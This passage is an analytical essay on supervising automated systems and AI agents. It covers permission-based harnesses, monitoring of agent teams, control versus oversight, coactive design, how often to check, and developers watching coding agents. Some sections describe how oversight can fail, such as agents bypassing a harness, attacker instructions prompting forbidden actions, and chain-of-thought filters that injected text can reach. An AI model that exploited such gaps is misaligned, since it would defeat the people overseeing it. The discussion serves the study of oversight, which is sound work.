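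Gu and Zhu's most instructive result concerns a freeze on releases. After an incident, no new version may go live until the freeze ends. In one design, a rollout completes by itself once it has started, so if an incident occurs before it finishes, the release goes live during the freeze. Since the supervisor can prevent neither the incident nor the completion, it has to forbid the start. In the factory, the first machine only had to wait for an empty buffer, but waiting doesn't help here because an incident can follow any start. No safe supervisor can therefore ever allow a deployment. Gu and Zhu solve this by splitting the rollout in two, so that a completed rollout waits for a separate "publish" step that the supervisor can refuse. The net then has 32 possible states, and only the two in which a release went live during a freeze are forbidden.

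A human supervisor with the same powers would have been just as helpless against the original design, because the flaw lay in what the position allowed its holder to prevent. This is what one would expect on the functional view.

In Sheridan's definition people supervise the computer, but here a reviewer's decision on whether to approve a release is an event in the process that the program supervises. Gu and Zhu's original design let the supervisor block this decision, and the computed rule did so because an approval that could never be used would leave the task unfinished. When they treated the decision as uncontrollable, no supervisor could be both safe and nonblocking.

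The guarantee is a mathematical proof about the net, and it covers the real system only under four assumptions: the record is correct at the start, it changes in step with the real system, it marks every unsafe situation as forbidden, and nothing bypasses the harness. Each can fail in ordinary ways. For example, the software that translates requests might mistake a command to delete the live database for one to delete a test copy, and Gu and Zhu consider this translation the part most prone to error. The agent might also reach the deployment service directly through a command line. If the harness observes an event that the net does not allow for, it stops admitting actions and calls a person, but it can't do this for an event that nobody reports. The person then has the role that Sheridan once described, taking care of what the engineers didn't understand.

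The proof also covers only which actions occur, in what order and how often, so it does not rule out a permitted deployment that contains a back door or a malicious change that a person approves. The separate program that checks the details of each call might catch these problems, but Gu and Zhu do not analyze it.

Language models add a complication that factories don't have. If the supervisor forbids a machine to start, the machine stands still. A language model receives an error message and may ask again, and each attempt costs another run of the model. Gu and Zhu illustrate this with a simple choice. An agent can finish its task directly or first take a harmless detour. It proposes the detour with probability *a*. Once on the detour, it proposes a forbidden action with probability *b* and otherwise proposes to finish. The maximally permissive supervisor allows the detour, and the expected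 number of proposals is

1 + *a*/(1 − *b*).

A stricter supervisor that refuses the detour needs 1/(1 − *a*) proposals on average. Suppose the agent chooses the detour half the time and then, because of an attacker's instruction, proposes the forbidden action 99 times out of 100. Both supervisors are safe, but the permissive one needs 51 proposals on average and the strict one needs two. The calculation assumes that a refusal does not change what the agent proposes next, which is doubtful for a model that can read the error message. Still, a supervisor that forbids as little as possible may end up refusing more proposals, as human managers will recognize.

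### Granting permission and setting goals

These supervisors do only part of the job that Sheridan described. Comparing the operator of the SUPERMAN robot arm with the supervisor of the two machines makes the difference plain:

| Task | SUPERMAN's operator | Supervisor of the two machines |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | decides which valve to open and how to tell that it is open | none: engineers write the requirements beforehand |
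| Teaching | records positions and enters commands | none: the machines already have their routines |
| Monitoring | watches the arm on video | follows every event |
| Intervening | stops the arm or takes over | forbids a start or a repair |
| Learning | adjusts the program after a run | none: engineers revise the model and recalculate |

The automaton is better than a person at monitoring, at least within its model, because its monitoring never lapses. It can intervene only by withholding permission. Engineers do the other three tasks in advance. In Gu and Zhu's harness, the language model plans and the supervisor decides whether the model may proceed. In SUPERMAN, by contrast, the supervisor planned and the system below it carried out the plan.

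A supervisor in the widened sense must be able to set subgoals, which a pure permission rule can't do, and neither can a filter that can only block messages. Forbidding all options but one can come close to commanding, but only if the agent already has a goal that requires it to act. With road *c* closed, the delivery agent has to take road *a* to reach the café, but closing the road doesn't give it the goal of getting there. Similarly, the supervisor of the two machines could forbid everything except repairing the first machine, and the machine might still stay broken. Wonham and colleagues note that the theory can represent forced actions when an engineer needs them, so the limitation isn't absolute. However, a supervisor that regularly forced actions would be doing what they call a controller's work.

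The theory shows that an artificial supervisor can fill a position with precisely defined power, and that the limits of that power don't depend on who holds it. It doesn't show that an automaton can fill Sheridan's position, although its vocabulary suggests this. To support that claim, the functional view has to rely on programs that also set goals, such as the lead agents that divide work among coding agents. "Any system can be a supervisor" is true only if it means any system that does the work of supervising, whatever it consists of, and not any system that is merely placed above another.

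### Supervisors of supervisors

Once programs can supervise, they can also supervise other supervisors, and each new one has to do its job. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, examines this with the economics of employment. A system's designer, whom he calls the principal, employs *n* worker agents and cannot see how much effort each makes. The principal sees only a total with some random error,

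*y* = *e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ + *ε*, with Var(*ε*) = *G*(*n*)*σ*²/*m*.

Here *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the workers' efforts, *σ*² is the basic uncertainty of the measurement, and *G*(*n*) grows faster than the team. A supervisory agent can reduce the error by putting more effort *m* into monitoring. The workers receive a fixed payment plus a share of *y*. They dislike risk, so the principal can motivate them for less money when monitoring makes the measurement more accurate.

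But the principal cannot see *m* either. A supervisor on a fixed salary would have no reason to monitor. Ray's principal therefore also gives the supervisor a share *β* of the measured total. The supervisor dislikes risk too, and by monitoring the team it makes its own pay more predictable. It chooses

*m* = *βσ*√(*rG*(*n*)/2*k*),

where *r* is its aversion to risk and *k* the cost of monitoring. With identical workers who each receive a share *b*, the best choice for the principal is *β* = *b*√(*n*/2), so the supervisor's pay should depend more on results as the team grows.

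Ray finds that such a supervisor is worth its cost only when performance is moderately hard to measure. When performance is easy to measure, the alternative is sufficient: a mechanical monitor, which has a fixed accuracy and needs no motivation. When performance is very hard to measure, motivating a supervisor costs too much. The main benefit of a supervisor is that it makes larger teams practical. If *G*(*n*) grows as the square of *n*, Ray's formulas imply that a supervisor is worth employing only if the best team with one is more than twice as large as the best team without one.

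The analysis is theoretical, and its weakest part is the supervisor's motive. If *r* is zero, *m* is zero too, so a supervisor that didn't mind risk would not monitor at all. Ray suggests that an artificial agent may dislike low payments because they could exhaust its computing budget. That may hold for agents that trade on their own account, but a program that checks another program's work usually has no income to protect. The supervisor in the model can also be lazy, but it cannot send a false report or make a deal with the workers. The useful part of the analysis is the more general point that anyone who delegates supervision also has to supervise the supervisor.

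If every supervisor needs a supervisor, the chain never ends, yet every real chain ends with something that nobody supervises in the same way. This problem applies equally to human and artificial supervisors, although people sometimes treat it as a reason to put a human at the top. Sheridan's human operators overlooked things and trusted machines too much, so exempting people from supervision requires a separate reason. Answerability may be one, but it only determines who owes an explanation and doesn't make the top supervisor more reliable.

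The chain of supervision ends differently in the two models. In Ray's model, the principal doesn't watch the supervisor and relies on a contract, which assumes that the supervisor dislikes risk. Gu and Zhu rely on a proof, which assumes that the net matches the real system. In both cases an assumption replaces the missing supervisor, and somebody still has to check that assumption from time to time.

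That occasional check differs from running the system. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight, which they think others often confuse. Control takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or takes place after operation, and it often serves to detect failures, repair them or give people an incentive to avoid more. It can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. Under this distinction, the supervisor of the two machines exercises control, while an inspector who reads its records every month exercises oversight. Sheridan's operator does some of both, intervening during a run and learning from it later.

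Manheim and Homewood want regular reviews of the supervision itself, because it can stop working even if none of its parts has changed. Their example is a self-driving car designed on the assumption that someone inside can take over in heavy rain. If the owner starts using it to transport children, that assumption is false. A supervisor inside the car might not notice, because every component works as before. A review of how people use the car would reveal the problem, and it wouldn't have to be continuous. This seems the most realistic way to end a chain of supervisors. The last link is then a slow, fallible review instead of another supervisor, which can be adequate if the links below it rarely change.

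Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors working side by side can each be nonblocking and still bring a system to a standstill together. For example, if one forbids a release before the security scan and the other forbids the scan before the release, neither can ever happen, although either rule would be harmless alone. The supervisors therefore need coordination, and Wonham and colleagues report that computing it can be as hard as computing one supervisor for the whole system.

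### Where the system ends

A chain of supervisors presupposes that one can tell where one system stops and the next begins. Manheim and Homewood show that this isn't always clear. Suppose an automated production line has a person at the end who rejects faulty products. One can describe the inspector as an outside overseer who corrects the line's mistakes, or describe the line and the inspector as a single system with a control built in. The same people and machines do the same things under both descriptions. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to the managers who document the system, but add that it has practical consequences for how people run it.

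Their software example is harder to picture as two parts. A language model may be able to produce an unacceptable answer but reject it in its chain of thought, the working it writes before the final answer. Manheim and Homewood prefer to treat the whole model as one system and the filtering as a control inside it, though it could look like one system that writes and another that supervises. If the filtering fails, the system's own control has failed, because there is no outside overseer.

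The functional view faces a serious objection. If a supervisor is defined by its position in a structure, and that structure depends on where someone draws a boundary, then anyone can create or remove a supervisor by redrawing the boundary. Ramadge and Wonham sharply separate the controlled system from the agent that controls it. They concede that this distinction "might seem artificial" in some cases, mainly in computing, but keep it because it makes the problem easier to state.

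Part of the answer is that both descriptions of the production line can be true. The inspector oversees the line, and a plant manager may supervise the line and the inspector together. Similarly, a foreman is a boss to some people and a subordinate to others, but that doesn't make being a boss a matter of opinion. Anyone who calls a system a supervisor has to specify what it supervises.

That isn't enough for software, where someone could divide a single program in two and call one half the supervisor. Engineers have to be able to test whether the division is real. Gu and Zhu's assumption that nothing bypasses the harness suggests a test. The supervisor is separate from the agent only if the agent can neither act on the world without passing the check nor alter the record the check relies on. A harness that holds the only passwords to the tools meets this standard, but filtering in a chain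 of thought does not, because the same model writes both the answer and the objection to it, and an attacker's text reaches both.

A boundary of this kind can lie inside a single system in the legal sense. An employer's sifting agent and the agent above it would probably form such a system, but the upper agent can still supervise the lower one if the lower one cannot bypass it.

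## The view that supervision is the wrong model

In supervisory control, one party sets the goals and the other carries them out and reports back, whether the supervisor is a person or a program. Some engineers and philosophers think this division is itself the problem, so changing who supervises can't fix it. In their view, a person and a capable machine on the same job depend on each other throughout, and a model in which one directs and the other executes leaves out much of what makes the work succeed.

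### Dividing a job and sharing it

The most detailed alternative is coactive design, a method for building robots that work with people. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, treat supervisory control as the best-known way of allocating tasks, in which people hand tasks to machines and then monitor them. They object that the best allocation may change during the work, and that allocating tasks doesn't settle how the parties will coordinate. In an earlier paper, also called *Coactive Design*, they compare joint work to a duet, which is a different activity from playing a solo even though the music may be the same.

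Joint work depends on what Johnson and colleagues call interdependence, the relationships the parties use to manage their need for each other. A blind person needs a guide dog to find a safe path, and once the dog is there, it needs the person to tell it where to go. Both are "hard" dependencies, because the walk can't happen without them. A "soft" dependency is optional but makes the work go better, as when a colleague says "watch your step". Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft dependencies well is what separates great teams from good ones.

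A system needs three properties to support these relationships. Observability means each party can perceive the relevant parts of the other's condition and knowledge of the task. Predictability means each behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does through commands, suggestions or warnings.

### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues applied the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in simulation. Operators controlled a humanoid robot called Atlas over a link with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The team first worked out what each part of picking up the hose required and who could supply it:

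| Part of the job | Robot | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping balance while stepping | has to manage alone | can add little because of the delay |
| Recognizing the hose | cannot | can easily, from the video |
| Positioning the hand | can, but not reliably | can, but not reliably |
| Checking the grip | cannot | can, from a suitable viewpoint |

Simple allocation works for balance and for recognizing the hose, but not for positioning the hand, which neither party could do reliably. The team therefore let either party position the hand, with some help from the other.

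The robot could not recognize the hose, so the operator dragged a virtual hose into a three-dimensional model of the scene, which gave the robot a place to walk to and reach for. The robot's estimate of its own position tended to drift, which moved the virtual hose visibly out of line with the sensor data. The operator could then see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back, and did so 34 times over five runs.

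Before the real arm moved, a virtual arm on the screen showed where it would go, which made the arm predictable. The virtual arm was green if the real arm could reach that position and red if it couldn't. The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by dragging the virtual arm, which was much easier than setting each joint. The team kept joint-by-joint control for the remaining one percent, and three of the five runs would have failed without it.

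The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt as a script and replaying it. The replay failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The team then played the script one step at a time, with a preview of each step. The operator could see a mistake coming, but could only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

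A program in the operator's place would have done no better with the first script, because nobody could look at the grip and correct it. This supports the claim that replacing the supervisor can leave the real fault uncorrected. In the competition, the operator used an average of ten scripts per run, and only half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures.

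The team won with 52 of 60 points, 13 more than the runner-up. But the teams differed in their walking software and much else, so we can't tell from the score how much coactive design contributed. The three versions of the script are more direct evidence, because the team changed the operator's part while the job stayed the same. Still, the team was debugging, not running a controlled experiment.

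The method also requires a lot of the operator's attention. On average, the operator paused scripts nine times and corrected seven of their steps per run, in runs of at most half an hour, so one person could hardly supervise ten robots this way.

### Four limits of supervisory control

Tsamados and colleagues make a broader case in *AI and Ethics*, identifying four limits of supervisory control, mostly from military experience. One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people lose awareness when they watch automation instead of operating it. After friendly-fire incidents with its Patriot missile system, the US Army admitted that operators commonly lost track of the aircraft on their screens.

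A fixed division of tasks can also stop making sense when conditions change. Engineers can list the conditions in which a system may operate and have it call a person when they no longer hold, but in a complicated environment the list will be incomplete. The longer a system has performed well, the more its operator trusts it and the more readily they accept a wrong answer.

Supervisors also tend to concentrate on technical performance and neglect legal and social risks. A surveillance drone may fly perfectly while it films people whom its owner has no right to film. The operator then has to stop the drone even though it shows no malfunction, and an alarm for engine trouble won't help.

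Tsamados and colleagues think that foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and adapted to many uses, make these problems worse. They process too much data too quickly for a person to keep up. They are also poor at recognizing tasks they can't do, and their behavior varies so much that an operator may not know what an anomaly looks like. A display that showed everything relevant would overwhelm the operator. People who feel less in control of an outcome may also feel less responsible for it.

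They therefore distinguish negative control, in which a person steps in when something goes wrong, from positive control, in which a person keeps contributing to what the system does. They argue that supervision provides only negative control, and they turn to human-machine teaming for positive control. In such teams, people and artificial agents adjust their roles as they work.

Such a team needs a shared understanding of the task and of each member's limits, communication in both directions, commitments, and conventions. Suppose a developer and an agent are repairing a website together. Both know that the customer database is off limits. The agent reports that it is unsure about the payment page and commits to leaving the login page alone while the developer edits it. After a few such jobs, they have a convention of stopping to talk when a test fails.

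Part of this argument is now out of date. In 2024, Tsamados and colleagues pointed out that foundation models had become more capable but still needed regular prompting and checking, which fits a partner better than a subordinate. Agents that work alone for hours need much less prompting, though there is more to check at the end.

The argument also has a gap, because most of the difficulties that make a model hard to supervise make it hard to work with too. A model that acts too quickly for a supervisor to follow is also too quick for a teammate. Tsamados and colleagues concede that shared understanding is probably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, because the models' inner workings are difficult to interpret. They also report that research on teaming has focused more on performance than on human control, and they cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experiments,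 most of which took place in laboratories with simulations and games. They add that supervisory control might become the main approach again if AI development turned toward more predictable systems.

### Loops and turns

Two papers from 2026 criticize the vocabulary of supervision. *Humanwashing* accepts that Sheridan's diagram of a remote robot shows a real loop, in which information comes in from the sensors and instructions go back to the actuators. A system that scores loan applications has no such loop, because it gathers information from many places and its decision doesn't normally return to them. Calling the employee who signs the decision a "human in the loop" implies control that the employee may not have. The label can even be an advantage under European data protection law, because some of the law's safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions.

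Adding a person also doesn't reliably improve the decision. *Humanwashing* cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on decisions but better on creative tasks. It also tended to do worse when the AI was better than the person, and better when it wasn't. These findings count against careless claims about the benefits of human-AI teams as much as those about oversight.

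The criticism of the metaphor is right about loan scoring, but Sheridan's strict definition already excludes that case because it requires the computer to close a control loop of its own. A coding agent does have a return path, since the result of each command affects which command it chooses next. *Humanwashing* also makes an exception for systems that learn interactively from a person's feedback, but notes that this loop is meant to improve the system, not to oversee it.

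The other criticism, made by Foster (2026) in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, is that people cannot command an agent that is always running. Most software is designed for a user who gives a command, sees the response and so knows what the program is doing. A continuously running agent acts between observations, so the decisions behind a problem may be long past by the time somebody notices it. Foster thinks that even supervisory control generally assumes separate episodes with clear turns.

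That describes a chatbot better than it describes Sheridan's idea, in which the computer keeps working between commands. Foster's distinction between executing a policy and generating one is a better argument. A conventional program follows rules that somebody can inspect before it starts. An agent given a goal in ordinary language works out its course of action along the way, so its supervisor can't have approved that course beforehand, and "execute" is too weak a word for what the agent does.

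Foster nevertheless keeps a human supervisor, whose role shifts from commanding to monitoring, intervening and deciding which agents deserve attention, perhaps with the help of automated supervisors. He presents this as extending existing ideas rather than replacing them.

### The supervisory reply

A defender of supervisory control can point out that teams still need someone who can stop the work. If the agent wants to publish the repaired website and the developer doesn't, one of them has to prevail, even if they agree about nearly everything else. Even descriptions of teaming give the human a supervisor's powers. One definition that Tsamados and colleagues quote includes the human's ability to intervene in ongoing processes, revise goals and add constraints.

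Robots designed by the coactive method also have a supervisor. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) describes one such robot. The operator sets the destination, one program plans the robot's path, and another plans its footsteps. By default, each plan is held until the operator approves or rejects it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives coactive design as the motivation for its "authoring and supervision interfaces".

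Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives the person time to stop the computer, but the accompanying list of functions doesn't include stopping. They present this as a flaw of thinking in levels, but it is equally a reminder that somebody in the arrangement needs the power to stop the computer.

Cooperation can also be hierarchical. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a 1998 scheme by Millot and Lemoine that includes "vertical cooperation", in which the higher-level agent has authority and takes responsibility for decisions but can ask the lower-level one for advice.

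Sheridan's five tasks include teaching and learning, so the charge that supervision is only negative control is unfair to him. SUPERMAN also had much of what coactive design requires, since its operator could follow the program on a display and run it step by step, much as in the final version of the hose script. In a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan says that people and automatic machines do better together than either does alone, and that the person usually acts as supervisor.

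One weakness of the reply is that Sheridan's tasks cover what the supervisor does for the machine but little of what the machine should do for the supervisor. An engineer could provide for all five and still build the first hose script, which hid the grip from the only party able to check it. Coactive design requires the engineer to ask, step by step, what each party needs from the other. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) go further and argue that the ability to work in a team should guide which capabilities AI developers build.

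Mutual direction is the least developed part of the coactive case. The operator directed the robot constantly, while the robot influenced the operator mainly by showing what it could and couldn't do. Johnson and colleagues count a warning as a form of direction, but by that standard any alarm directs the people it alerts. They also describe an earlier robot, by Fong, that showed its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Fong's robot and its operator shared initiative more genuinely, although the supervisor in McCandlish's 1967 work already had a machine that could ask for further instructions.

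Real mutual direction would also carry a security risk. If an agent can redirect its human partner, an attacker who misleads the agent could redirect the person too. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey, criticizes the coactive approach for neglecting robustness and security.

On this evidence, coactive design is a better way to build a supervised system, but not yet an alternative to supervision. It would become an alternative if some jobs went better when nobody had the final say, or when the final say passed back and forth.

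### What each side would have to show

To show that, advocates of teaming would need an experiment in which the same people do the same job with the same agent, displays and stop button. In one condition the person would remain the supervisor throughout, and in the other the roles could shift. If the advantage of teaming disappeared once both conditions had equally good displays, it would have come from the interface. The trials would also have to last long enough for conventions to form, and include one person working with many agents, where constant collaboration is hardest to maintain.

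Speed and points would not be enough to evaluate a human–AI team, since a team may be fast even when its human member can no longer stop it. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) examine human control, which is harder to measure. They study how team design affects it when AI helps decide which patients to treat first in a pandemic.

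Defenders of supervision have to show that a supervisor who can stop the work but takes no part in it will understand it well enough to know when to stop it, and will learn of problems in time. If people who share the work regularly catch failures that people who only watch it miss, supervisors will have to do some of the work. A program that takes over the monitoring would also have to catch those failures.

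## How rarely a supervisor can look

How soon a supervisor learns of a failure, and so can stop it, depends largely on how often they look. Read strictly, the continuity condition requires them to look all the time. Few processes change fast enough to justify that, and a person who watches one machine constantly can do little else. The right interval between looks can be calculated, at least where someone can estimate the burden of each look and how quickly things go wrong.

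### How information ages

Sheridan modeled how often a supervisor should check a process in 1970, two decades before he put "continually" into his definition. In his model, the supervisor takes a reading, sets the controls as well as the reading allows, and leaves them alone until the next one. Each reading carries a penalty, but between readings the process drifts away from the state the supervisor saw, so the settings suit it less and less.

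Let *W*(*T*) be the total payoff the supervisor can expect during a wait of *T* hours, and *C* the cost of a reading. In simplified notation, the best wait maximizes the average net payoff per hour,

*G*(*T*) = (*W*(*T*) − *C*)/*T*.

The supervisor has to calculate *W* before taking the reading, by averaging over the possible readings and the best setting for each. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis because it estimates the value of information before anyone has it.

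Suppose a chemical process earns 10 dollars an hour just after an adjustment, and the rate then falls by 2 dollars every hour. Over a wait of *T* hours it earns 10*T* − *T*². If a reading costs 4 dollars, the net average per hour is *G*(*T*) = 10 − *T* − 4/*T*, which is highest at two hours. By then the process is earning 6 dollars an hour, the same as the net average for the whole cycle. Whenever earnings decline steadily, the best policy is to wait while the process earns more than this average and to look as soon as it earns less.

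For some processes the best policy is never to look. Suppose a supervisor must estimate a quantity that varies around a known average, such as the humidity in a warehouse, and the hourly penalty is the square of the error. Always assuming the average gives an expected penalty of *σ*² per hour, where *σ*² is the variance of the humidity. If the correlation between readings *t* hours apart is exp(−*t*/*τ*), using a reading taken *t* hours ago reduces this to *σ*²(1 − exp(−2*t*/*τ*)). The reduction shrinks as the reading ages and totals *σ*²*τ*/2 over all future time. With a variance of 4 and a *τ* of three hours, a reading reduces the total penalty by at most 6. If taking the reading adds a penalty of 7, the supervisor should rely on the average.

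People don't follow such rules closely. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had people predict a randomly wandering signal at their own pace. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of their predictions. People consistently avoided long intervals, even when the optimal strategy called for them. To measure how far each person's behavior was from the best strategy, Sheridan and Rouse also calculated which signal properties would have made that person's choices most nearly optimal.

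So these people looked too often. The result may not apply in a control room, because their only task was to predict the signal. A supervisor with other work has a reason to err by looking too rarely.

### When failures are sudden

Many supervisors need to find out whether something has broken, rather than track a drifting quantity. A simpler model, offered here only as an illustration, covers that case. Each look incurs a loss of *C*, failures occur at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, and each undetected failure incurs a loss of *L* per hour. A look always reveals a failure, and the supervisor repairs it at once.

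With a look every *T* hours, a failure waits *T*/2 on average before the supervisor finds it. The cost per hour is therefore about

*C*/*T* + *rLT*/2.

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

*T* = √(2*C*/(*rL*)).

The approximation is good as long as failures are rare within a single interval. Some examples:

| Cost of a look | Failures per hour | Loss per undetected hour | Best interval | Total cost per hour |
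|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 hour | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 100 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 6 minutes | 100 |

The best interval between looks is proportional to the square root of the cost of a look, so cutting that cost to a hundredth shortens the interval only to a tenth. The total cost also falls to a tenth. This is the economic case for having a program do the looking, provided that it detects what a person would have detected.

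The interval does not need to be exact. In the first row, looking every two hours or every 30 minutes, instead of every hour, raises the hourly total from 10 to 12.5. A rough estimate of *r* and *L* is therefore good enough for choosing between an hour and two hours, though not between an hour and a day.

The model assumes that a failure keeps doing damage until somebody finds it, so it doesn't apply when damage is sudden and permanent. If the damage becomes irreversible five minutes after a failure, a supervisor who looks once an hour will be in time for one failure in twelve, and one who looks every six minutes will be in time for five in six. When an agent deletes a database, the damage is immediate, and no schedule of looks can prevent it. The protection has to be in place before the agent starts, as with the escalation triggers of anticipatory oversight.

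### One person and many machines

The time a supervisor spends looking away from one machine is time available for others. Engineers call the number of machines that one person can tend the fan-out. If a robot needs *I* minutes of the operator's attention and can then do without it for *N* minutes, the operator can serve

(*I* + *N*)/*I*

robots in turn. With one minute of attention and nine minutes of independent work, that makes ten. The operator also needs time to notice which robot to serve next and to remember what it was doing. If this switching takes half a minute each time, each robot occupies the operator for a minute and a half in every ten, and the fan-out drops to six.

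Even six is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the robots need help one after another. Requests that arrive at random form a queue. In the standard model, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, the average wait is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average service time, where *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy. If an operator takes a minute per request on average and is busy half the time, machines wait an average of one minute for help. If the operator is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is nine minutes, during which the machine stands idle or continues to go wrong.

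Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, measured the effect of team size by having 16 people each supervise teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in a search-and-rescue mission. The robots had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from a building whose layout nobody knew at the start. The operator gave a robot a destination by dragging a marker, and the robot found its own way there. To pick up an object, the robot needed the operator's help with a visual search, simulated by finding a given city on a map of the United States. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

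The number of objects peaked at about six robots, while the number of lost robots rose steadily with team size. The score was highest with four to six robots. An earlier experiment with 12 people showed the same trend.

Having more robots didn't have to lower the score, since an operator with eight could have left two outside, as three people did. Most sent too many into the building in the first minute, then spent the last minute calling robots back before they had picked anything up, and lost some anyway. The display showed warnings about robots that were idle, waiting for help or about to run out of time, but not about operators starting more work than they could finish, and many operators didn't realize they had done this.

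Crandall and colleagues then built a model that calculated which robot the operator should attend to next. They concluded from a second experiment that the system should use these calculations to guide operators rather than dictate to them, because small changes in an unpredictable mission could make the model wrong and operators needed room to use their own judgment. In sparse supervisory control, where a few commanders look after many vehicles, the fan-out formula gives a ceiling on the number of vehicles, but people reach it only if they also divide their attention well.

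### The out-of-the-loop problem

All these calculations assume that a person who looks will understand what they see and be able to act on it. The out-of-the-loop problem makes that doubtful. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defense, divides the problem into the loss of situation awareness and the decay of skill. It uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next.

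In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task to different degrees with an expert system, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had shifted from working out the answer themselves to passively receiving it.

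This kind of delay comes on top of the wait for the next look. If a supervisor checks every six minutes but needs another four to understand what has happened, a failure lasts seven minutes on average instead of three. Looking more often then helps less than the simple model suggests. Acting can also be difficult, even for someone who has been watching throughout. For example, SUPERMAN's two test operators strayed furthest from the path just after taking over the arm.

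Air defense is the best-known case. The Patriot missile system, which the Army introduced in the early 1980s, automates part of the decision to fire so that its crew can deal with more threats in less time. In both wars against Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored the system. But in 2003 they also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Hawley and colleagues call the number of such engagements unacceptable and attribute it to the system misclassifying friendly aircraft as threats.

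The error began in the machine, and the operator's job was to catch it. Patriot crews could look often, since they sat in front of a constantly updated display. Their arrangement met the continuity condition but still left them without a reliable picture of what was in the air. A constant supply of information is therefore not enough, because the supervisor also has to use it to understand the situation.

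Shorter, less frequent looks might not be worse. If passive watching is what erodes awareness, someone who returns every ten minutes and actively checks the state of each aircraft might understand more than someone who stares at the screen for hours. This is speculation, and it would hardly be practical in air defense, where an operator has seconds or minutes to respond to a missile. Hawley and colleagues consider more automation unavoidable there because threats approach so fast. They look for improvement in system design, job aids, and the selection and training of operators, whose work has changed from fighting one target at a time to managing a pool of weapons.

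AI agents leave a supervisor even less time to intervene. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined 240 documented testing practices to see whether they would work for such systems. They found that opacity, adaptation and delegation between agents make it harder for an operator to keep an accurate understanding of the system, increase the operator's load and reduce the time to intervene. Delegation also speeds up activity, and the consequences of a failure arrive sooner.

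Richard and colleagues conclude that an operator's presence alone does not establish human oversight. They identify this weakness but do not measure it, because that would take experiments with people, which the practices they reviewed didn't cover. They also find that an agent that keeps a memory changes slightly from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. This directly affects the choice of interval, because a failure rate estimated last month may no longer be right, and a schedule based on it needs checking from time to time.

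### What developers do while an agent works

Software developers decide many times a day whether to watch an agent or look away. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, researchers at KAIST in South Korea and Carnegie Mellon University observed 19 developers with between three and 26 years of experience. Each brought a real task that would take about 40 minutes, such as fixing bugs in a trading system or adding tests to a website, and worked on it with their usual agents while thinking aloud. Afterwards the researchers explained Sheridan's five tasks to them and asked them to draw how they themselves supervise. From the drawings and recordings they derived seven stages:

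| Stage | What the developer does | Closest of Sheridan's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | writes down goals, limits and success criteria for the agent | planning and initial teaching |
| Monitor | reads the agent's reasoning, commands and changes as they appear | monitoring |
| Wait | leaves the agent running and does something else | none |
| Review | inspects and tests the finished work | part of monitoring |
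| Teach | tells the agent what to correct | teaching after an intervention |
| Manual Fix | corrects the code by hand | intervening |
| Update Assets | records lessons in files that guide later work | learning |

Planning and the first round of teaching merge because the agent can read a plan that the developer writes in ordinary language. SUPERMAN's operator had to turn a plan into recorded positions and twelve commands.

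Waiting is the stage with no counterpart in Sheridan's list. The developers distinguished it from monitoring. Some used the time to plan the next job or supervise another agent, while one said, "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube." Others alternated between reading and leaving, and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong when they returned. This is much like Sheridan's 1970 supervisor, who samples a process and then leaves it alone, except that the developers chose their intervals by feel.

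Forty minutes is a short time, and people sharing their screen with researchers probably watch their agents more closely than usual. To see practice over longer periods, the researchers selected 102 Reddit discussions from three developer forums between May and August 2026, and collected 1,114 passages about supervision from 30 of them. Review accounted for 366 passages, waiting for 74 and monitoring for 73, so checking finished work came up five times as often as watching it in progress. The counts show what people write about, not how they spend their time, and the selection favored discussions with many passages on supervision.

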